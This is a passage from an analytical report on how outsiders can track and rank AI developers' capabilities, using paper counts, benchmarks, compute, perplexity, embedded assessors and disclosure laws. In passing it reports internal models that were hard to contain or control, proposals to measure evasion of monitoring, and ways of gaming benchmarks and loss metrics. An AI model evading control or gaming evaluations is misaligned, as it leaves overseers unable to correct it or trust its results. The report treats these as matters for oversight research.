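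The papers still differ in reliability. Maier notes that OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry manuscripts, none of which had a Lean proof, after someone found a sign error. The papers also differ in content. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two outside mathematicians found a second major result in the matrix paper that OpenAI had not noticed. It concerns how hard it is to check that every item in a list is different.

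Two laboratories sometimes solve the same problem, which allows a rough comparison. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of a conjecture from the 1970s called VP ≠ VNP. It implies that computing the permanent, a particular sum of products of a matrix's entries, takes a number of additions and multiplications that eventually outgrows any fixed power of $n$. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the minimum numbers of steps that they proved, where $c$ stands for some positive constant in each case:

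$$\text{Anthropic: } e^{c(\log n)^{4/3}} \qquad \text{OpenAI: } e^{c(\log n)^{5/4}}$$

Anthropic released its result a few hours before OpenAI did, and Anthropic's result is somewhat stronger. That agrees with the November ranking on the ECI, but one problem is weak evidence for a ranking. OpenAI may have had its proof for weeks, and the two companies may have used very different amounts of computing power. It is safer to conclude that both had systems capable of solving a problem that experts had failed to solve for more than 40 years.

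### When the author doesn't own the model

The organization that publishes an AI-produced result may not be the one that built the AI. In early November 2026, a start-up called Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The theorem means that, on all but a small fraction of inputs, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the company's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day.

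The proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture lists "PSI Research" as its author. An accurate database would therefore credit PSI with a paper and Anthropic with nothing, although the proof is evidence that Anthropic had a very capable model it had not released. It is unclear how much credit the model deserves. Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, says he doesn't know what PSI's own software contributed. He adds in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that PSI told him about the proof several weeks before announcing it, so the capability existed before the paper was published.

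University researchers also publish work done with public models. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a faster method for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. They wrote that the main ideas came entirely from AI and that they had checked and simplified them.

| Result | Who released it | System that found it |
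|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication exponent | OpenAI | An internal OpenAI model |
| Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture | PSI | PSI's software with a non-public Anthropic model |
| Minimum spanning trees | Khanna, Putterman and Song | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, for the main ideas |

An analyst could deal with this by recording the model named in each paper alongside the authors' employers. This works only when authors name the model, and a popular model will appear more often than an equally good one with fewer users.

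Even with the right owner, a proof shows only that a system could do at least this much, given enough computing power and whatever help people provided. The absence of a proof is harder to interpret. Aaronson was surprised that his conjecture was missing from OpenAI's October release. He assumed OpenAI had tried it, and wondered whether it was much harder than the problems the model did solve. A missing paper might mean that a laboratory failed, never tried, or succeeded without publishing.

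### Flyorov and the missing fission papers

The physicist Georgy Flyorov is the standard example of someone who correctly inferred secret research from an absence of papers. According to the Nuclear Museum, he and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered in 1940 that uranium nuclei sometimes split without any outside trigger. Two years later, while a lieutenant in the Red Army, he got hold of some recent foreign journals. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he noticed that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet one.

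Flyorov had reason to expect fission papers in the journals. Fission had been one of the liveliest subjects in physics since its discovery in late 1938, and his own finding was the kind of result that other physicists would normally follow up. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, quotes the view that the lack of any American response to his finding helped convince the Soviets that there was a bomb project. It also suggests a more ordinary reason, the Soviet Union's 1939 pact with Nazi Germany. But the pact can't explain why American physicists also stopped publishing fission papers for each other.

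Stalin had evidence besides the missing papers. Högselius and Klüppelberg write that Soviet intelligence had learned of the British and American efforts soon after Germany invaded in June 1941. The Soviet government ordered its scientists to resume uranium research in September 1942, and according to the Wilson Center, both intelligence reports and appeals from scientists had pushed Stalin towards a small weapons programme. Flyorov's inference was right, but it was probably not the best evidence. People also remember it because it was right, and nobody keeps a list of the scientists who wrongly inferred a secret project from a gap in a journal.

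### How much a silence is worth

Bayes' rule shows how far a silence should change someone's mind. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a laboratory has made a major advance that it is hiding. If it has, there is an 80% chance that it will publish nothing on the subject for six months. The missing number is how often a laboratory with nothing to hide would be just as quiet. If $A$ is a hidden advance and $S$ is silence, then

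$$P(A \mid S) = \frac{P(S \mid A)\,P(A)}{P(S \mid A)\,P(A) + P(S \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)}$$

If an innocent silence is rare, at 5%, the result is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.05 \times 0.9} = 0.64$$

and if it is common, at 50%, the result is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.1}{0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.9} = 0.15$$

In a hypothetical group of 100 such laboratories, ten have a hidden advance, and eight of those stop publishing. If four or five of the other 90 also stop, most of the laboratories that stopped have a hidden advance, but if 45 of the 90 stop, only eight of the 53 do.

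| Chance of silence with no hidden advance | How many times likelier silence is with one | Chance of a hidden advance, given silence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16 | 64% |
| 20% | 4 | 31% |
| 50% | 1.6 | 15% |
| 80% | 1 | 10% |

OpenAI and Anthropic are probably near the bottom of the table for research on making models more capable. Given its publication policy, Anthropic is about as likely to publish nothing on the subject whether or not it has made a major advance that year. Publishing nothing about training methods is normal for both companies, so it gives officials little reason for alarm. Google DeepMind still publishes enough for a gap to stand out, though its embargoes of up to six months make short gaps less informative than they used to be.

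In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from American and British journals, and he inferred that the work had become secret. Their absence was strong evidence because physicists in peacetime had published nearly everything. Widespread secrecy among AI companies has made this kind of inference much weaker. It also gives each company cover that it couldn't create alone, because a laboratory that stops publishing attracts much less attention when several others already have.

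### Topics and people that go quiet

A lack of papers on one topic can still be informative if the laboratory used to publish on it regularly. Suppose its papers on the topic appear at random times, at a steady average rate of $\lambda$ every six months. The chance of six months with no papers is then $e^{-\lambda}$. If the average is three papers, this chance is 5%, as in the first row of the table. If the average is 0.7, it is 50%, and the analyst learns little from the absence.

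This calculation accounts only for bad luck, but companies also close teams or move them to product work. If there is a 10% chance of such a change in any six months, the chance that a team with no hidden advance would publish nothing rises from 5% to about 14%, and the chance that the silence reflects a hidden advance falls from 64% to 38%. A 38% chance would justify a closer look, but not much more.

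When a laboratory stops publishing on a topic, an analyst could check whether university groups still publish on it. If they have stopped too, researchers may have lost interest. If they haven't, the analyst could use author lists to find who wrote the laboratory's earlier papers on the topic, and other public records may show whether those people still work there. If they have left or now publish on something else, that is an ordinary explanation. It is more suspicious if several people from one team stay at the company and all stop publishing at once.

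Related signs of a hidden advance are weaker evidence together than independent ones. Suppose there are two signs, that papers on a topic stop appearing and that an author stops publishing, and each is four times as likely if there is a hidden advance. If the signs are independent, together they are 16 times as likely, which raises the probability of an advance from 10% to 64%. But if the papers stopped because the topic's main author stopped publishing, the second sign adds nothing and the probability is 31%. A single reorganisation can stop both a whole team from publishing and papers on its topic from appearing, so the probability will often be closer to 31%.

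Cryptography would be a sensible topic to watch. OpenAI and Anthropic have been releasing results across theoretical computer science, so it would be noticeable if they released nothing on breaking widely used codes. That could mean either that they were withholding results or that their systems had found no such attacks. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, is "virtually certain" that AI laboratories are holding back at least one major result in this area. He bases this on several sources he considers reliable, rather than on missing papers, and is much less sure what the laboratories have found.

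## Other ways to monitor capability

An analyst who doesn't trust paper counts can test a company's models, study what it spends to build them, or rely on people with access to its internal data. All of these can be faster than waiting for citations, but outsiders usually need the company's cooperation to learn about its newest systems.

### Testing released models

Anyone with an account can start testing a released model the same day. Speed matters because leads are short. In mid-2026 data from Epoch AI, these models had the highest ECI score in turn:

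| Model | Company | Took the lead | ECI | Days in front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 November 2025 | 153.4 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 154.7 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 157.9 | 49 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | 161.3 | at least 54 |

The best model changed every month or two, but OpenAI held the lead for at least six months. Its lead was sometimes tiny. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released on the same day as GPT-5.3 Codex, scored only 0.3 points lower. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first with 174 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second.

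Even a short delay in publishing test results matters when the lead changes this quickly. If results take two weeks to appear, a model that leads for 23 days is correctly ranked first for only nine of them.

Benchmarks also become less useful for comparing models as scores approach the maximum. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 later scored 86.4%, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much more than 93% without cheating. GPT-4.1 was within three points of that limit, and Claude Fable 5.2 is more than 36 ECI points above GPT-4.1.

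Under the logistic formula behind the ECI, a test becomes less useful as models approach a perfect score. If models answer a fraction $p$ of the questions correctly, the information that each question gives about capability is proportional to $p(1-p)$. This is 0.25 when models score 50% and about 0.01 when they score 99%. A test on which the best models score 99% therefore needs about 25 times as many questions to separate them as well as a test on which they score 50%.

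Another problem is that models may have seen the questions during training. Weights & Biases, a company that sells tools for tracking training runs, notes that models trained on huge amounts of internet text often encounter test questions or close variants. Suppose a model can really solve 60% of a test but has memorised the answers to a fifth of it. Its score will be

$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.68$$

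An equally capable rival that had removed the questions from its training data would score eight points lower. Keeping the questions secret prevents this, but outsiders then have to trust whoever holds them.

A general score can also hide differences between subjects, so an official worried about hacking would need a score specific to cybersecurity. Open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months on the ECI but by six to seven months on a cybersecurity version, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

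### Votes and government tests

Some rankings use people's preferences instead of test questions. On LMArena, the best-known one, a user sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns these votes into ratings. The chance that model A beats model B is roughly

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are their ratings. A lead of 20 points means winning about 53% of votes, and a lead of 100 points about 64%.

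Votes on which of two model answers is better cover everyday requests that most benchmarks leave out, and there is no answer key to memorise. But people also vote for answers that are friendly or well laid out, and few voters could tell which of two research-level proofs is correct.

Companies can also choose which version to enter. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 reached second place with an experimental version tuned for conversation, which was not the version Meta released. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before the launch. Picking the best result inflates a rating even if no version is better than the others. If 27 equally good versions each have a random error with a standard deviation of ten points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average.

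Government institutes mostly test for particular dangers, such as whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Developers have given the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) access to some models before release. In September 2025, CAISI also compared three Chinese models, all from DeepSeek, with four American ones on 19 benchmarks and found the best American model ahead on nearly all of them.

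Government testing institutes can keep their questions secret and draw on classified knowledge, which private testers generally can't. However, the institutes decide what to publish and when, and a government may prefer results that put its own country ahead. A test for one danger also can't be used to rank companies by general capability.

### Models that companies keep to themselves

The biggest gap in public testing is unreleased models. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had internal models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the strongest ones could be safely released, and staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

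Anthropic has since published charts that support the claim about capability. They include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, according to the Chinese article *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026). The November model scored well above Fable 5.2. A chart OpenAI published two days before the Axios report also included an unreleased November model.

Unreleased models could change the ranking if some companies hold them back longer than others. The highest public ECI score rose from 161 in June to 174 in November, or about 2.6 points a month. If internal models improve at the same pace, a company that holds its models back three months longer than its rivals will look about eight points weaker than it is. The gap between the first and fifth companies in mid-2026 was also about eight points.

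A company that stopped releasing its best models would fall in the public rankings even while its systems kept improving. Paper counts have the same weakness, because they miss research that companies don't publish. But most AI companies have a strong reason to release models, because they need customers.

### Computing power

A company needs computing power to train a model even if it never releases the model. To estimate how much, outsiders can multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the length of the training run and the fraction of the top speed that the chips achieve in practice. Suppose a company uses 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about $10^{15}$ operations a second, for 90 days at 35% of top speed. The total is

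$$10^5 \times 10^{15} \times (7.8 \times 10^6) \times 0.35 \approx 2.7 \times 10^{26}$$

If the company used half the chips for half the time, the total is only $6.8 \times 10^{25}$. Satellite pictures and purchase records may help estimate how many chips a company has, but they don't show how many it used for one model.

Even good estimates of computing power would not reliably show who is ahead. These are Epoch AI's figures for models released between July and September 2025:

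| Model | Company | Estimated operations | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | $5.0 \times 10^{26}$ | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | $6.6 \times 10^{25}$ | 150.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | $1.5 \times 10^{25}$ | 144.2 |
| Qwen3-235B (July version) | Alibaba | $4.8 \times 10^{24}$ | 145.0 |
| GLM-4.6 | Z.ai | $4.4 \times 10^{24}$ | 141.0 |

On these estimates, Grok 4 took 7.6 times as many operations to train as GPT-5 but scored about three points lower. Their confidence intervals overlap, so GPT-5 may not be better. Still, if computing power were a good guide to capability, a gap that large should have put Grok 4 clearly ahead. Alibaba's larger training run also didn't produce a higher score than its smaller one.

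Computing power separates the large developers from the smaller ones in this table. If each company is represented by its highest-scoring model, ranking by computing power puts only xAI and OpenAI in the wrong order, for a rank correlation of +0.8. With four companies, a random order would do at least this well one time in six.

Epoch AI also labels the two largest estimates "speculative". *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the AI news site Transformer, describes suggestions that xAI completed a run of $10^{27}$ operations, while other estimates are closer to $10^{26}$. If the lower figure is right and applies to Grok 4, xAI used only about 1.5 times as much computing power for it as OpenAI used for GPT-5.

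Better methods also make old comparisons misleading. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April 2026, scored 149.7 with an estimated $9.7 \times 10^{24}$ operations. It roughly matched GPT-5, released eight months earlier, with about a seventh of the computing power.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train. backslashN (2026) adds in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, that the figure includes the later stages of training. A reply to the post points out that the claim covers only "most" models, so the Fable and Mythos models could have used more.

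Anthropic's Sam McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If he is right, ranking companies by computing power underrates those with the best algorithms. Those companies also have the most valuable methods to keep out of their papers, so combining computing power with publication and citation counts might not correct the error.

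### Chips, money and hiring

A company's total computing power, like its paper count, reflects a lot of work that has little to do with its best model. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind used slightly under half of Google's computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had the equivalent of fewer than four million H100 chips, out of about 16 million in operation worldwide. A ranking by chips would therefore favour large technology companies over specialised AI laboratories.

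Financial figures can show which companies are expanding. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending was growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. This fits Anthropic's rise to first place, but some of the money pays for running existing models for customers. Epoch AI also published the third-quarter figure only on 18 November, after Claude Fable 5.2 was released.

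Revenue is an even less direct measure of capability. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, although China's best models have trailed the best American ones by only about seven months on average. Much of the difference in revenue comes from prices and access to customers.

Securities filings sometimes contain information about capability, and they are harder to distort than most company announcements because companies face legal penalties for misleading investors. In an amended filing in November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had reached its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than on observations of current ones. But many private companies publish no such filings, and Alphabet's accounts combine Google DeepMind with far larger businesses.

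Job advertisements can reveal a new project long before it produces a model or a paper. Epoch AI keeps a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's postings. A burst of advertisements for chip designers, for example, would suggest a plan to build chips. The advertisements wouldn't show whether the plan was working, and a company can keep sensitive jobs off its website.

Epoch AI also tracks how much OpenAI's researchers use coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay. The value of this use has recently doubled roughly every month. Heavier use could mean that AI is speeding up the company's research, or that researchers are giving agents more low-value work. Doubling every month would multiply the value by about 4,000 in a year, so this pace can't last long.

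### OpenAI's perplexity yardstick

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed comparing developers by perplexity, a measure that comes from training itself. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues for this measure and also suggests that laboratories agree on limits they won't cross until they understand and monitor their models better.

A language model learns in its first stage of training, called pretraining, to predict the next token in a text. Perplexity measures how well it does this on text that it has not seen. If the model gives the correct tokens the probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots, p_n$, then

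$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}$$

Loss is also called log-perplexity, and lower is better. Suppose the text has three tokens, to which the model gave probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%. The loss is

$$\frac{0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22}{3} \approx 0.77$$

and the perplexity is $e^{0.77}$, or about 2.15. On average, the model is about as uncertain as if it had to guess among 2.15 equally likely tokens.

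overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token was 37%, 40% and 47%. These differences add up over a long text. For 100 tokens, the third model would give the correct sequence a probability about three million times as high as GPT-4 would.

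OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on code it had kept out of their training. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. Officials would want to know about this sevenfold acceleration, which no paper count would have shown.

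The curve's shape may be unreliable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI admitted having little held-out data. He also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the acceleration could be an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

### What loss misses

In his reply to Pachocki, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool but sees three problems with using it as a limit. First, it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks such as solving science problems and writing code. Faisal gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI:

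| Model | Pretraining loss | Internal index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models had nearly identical losses but were 22 points apart on the index. Because GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss even though o3 was the most capable, a limit based only on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although capability rose a great deal over those almost three years.

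凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) explains Kaplan's second objection, which is that a company can easily make its model's loss look worse without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never outputs the letter Z could still be very capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because the calculation would take the logarithm of zero. They expect auditors to notice a trick like this, though subtler ones could be harder to catch.

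Companies usually want high benchmark scores to attract customers, but under a limit on capability they would want to look weak. A measure could therefore become less reliable as soon as regulators used it.

The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this could make models more likely to behave in ways that people don't intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. This is a serious objection to the limit, but it doesn't matter to someone who only wants to monitor progress.

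The main problem with using loss to rank companies is that their losses aren't comparable. OpenAI and Anthropic each use their own test data, and models split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 200. If one divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, but both models would still have to be tested on the same text. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily create a shared dataset. Until someone does, loss can show whether a company is speeding up, but not which company is ahead.

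Kaplan would also measure a model's overall capability after all training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These would cover much of what loss doesn't measure, but outsiders would again need access to the company to assess unreleased models.

### Assessors inside the companies

METR's assessment of Anthropic shows that inside information can be much better than public information for monitoring capability. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

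METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3. Scores on Anthropic's internal index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

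METR published the conclusions of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) a week after the work ended, so they were more current than any bibliometric indicator. But the report discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is also a common reason for withholding papers.

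Unlike a missing paper, however, a redaction is visible to readers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether METR's own findings depended on it, so readers know that something important is missing even though they can't check the reasoning.

Access also lets assessors challenge a company's own account. Anthropic's public risk report in August described the acceleration of its research as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

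METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but also found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of problems with a staff survey, such as its sample size.

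Reviewers still need the company's permission. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, describes a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI sought strict control over what reviewers could publish until at least 5 October. Anthropic said that reviewers it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports and usually removes only secret details.

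One idea discussed was to ban reviewers from working at two companies at once. This would protect trade secrets but make it harder to rank the companies, because a fair comparison needs the same people to use the same methods at several of them. METR has already worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so it would be well placed to make such a comparison if the companies agreed.

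In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Even a short delay could matter a lot to anyone using the reports to find out who is ahead, because some leads last less than a month.

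### Government access and disclosure laws

An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued in October that the result was a licensing system in practice. It pointed out that the Commerce Department had used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw two models, which became available again on 1 July.

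Thirty days of early access would be valuable to officials, and is longer than Gemini 3 Pro's lead lasted. It doesn't help anyone else unless the government publishes what it finds. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Access tied to a release also doesn't cover models that a company never plans to release.

California's SB 53, a disclosure law in force since January 2026, requires companies to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, which it defines as one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, so the law also covers some unreleased systems. The public doesn't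 normally see those summaries.

The European Union's AI Act uses a lower threshold of $10^{25}$ operations, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and report serious incidents. Regulators can also ask for technical documents that include the computing power used for training and the evaluation results, but the developer doesn't have to publish them.

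Neither law requires companies to publish a capability score that outsiders could compare. Both also use computing power to decide which models to cover, which can leave out strong ones. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's V4 Pro falls just below the European threshold, despite scoring almost as high as GPT-5, though the Commission can still designate such a model. According to IT之家, McCandlish thinks the Californian threshold could miss capable models too. Anthropic supported SB 53, but since June it has recommended lowering the threshold to $10^{25}$, which could bring more of its own models under the rules.

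### The sources compared

The table rates how useful each source is for three purposes an official might have: finding serious AI developers, ranking the leaders and getting warning of a change in who leads. The ratings are judgements based on the evidence above, not measurements.

| Source | Usual delay | Finding serious developers | Ranking the leaders | Warning of a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
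| Paper counts | A year or more | Fair, but can miss new companies | Poor | Poor, except when a regular publisher goes quiet |
| Citation counts | Several years | Fair, but can miss new companies | Poor, though citations per paper did better in 2023 | Very poor |
| ECI and other benchmarks | Days or weeks after release | Good | Good for released models | Quick to show a change, but no advance notice |
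| Preference votes | Days or weeks after release | Good | Fair for everyday tasks | Quick to show a change, but no advance notice |
| Government tests | Varies, and often unpublished | Fair | Fair for particular dangers | Good for officials with early access |
| Training compute | Months | Good | Poor | Fair, if outsiders can see new capacity |
| Spending, filings and hiring | Days for job postings, months for accounts | Good | Poor | Fair, but hard to interpret |
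| Pretraining loss | Up to the company | Poor, because few companies publish it | Poor until companies use the same test data | Good for a change of pace at one company |
| Embedded assessors | Weeks, if the company allows it | Poor, because they cover few companies | Potentially very good, with the same methods at each company | Good, but subject to redaction |
| Legal disclosures | From release onwards, with some reports confidential | Fair, but can miss efficient models | Poor | Fair for regulators, poor for the public |
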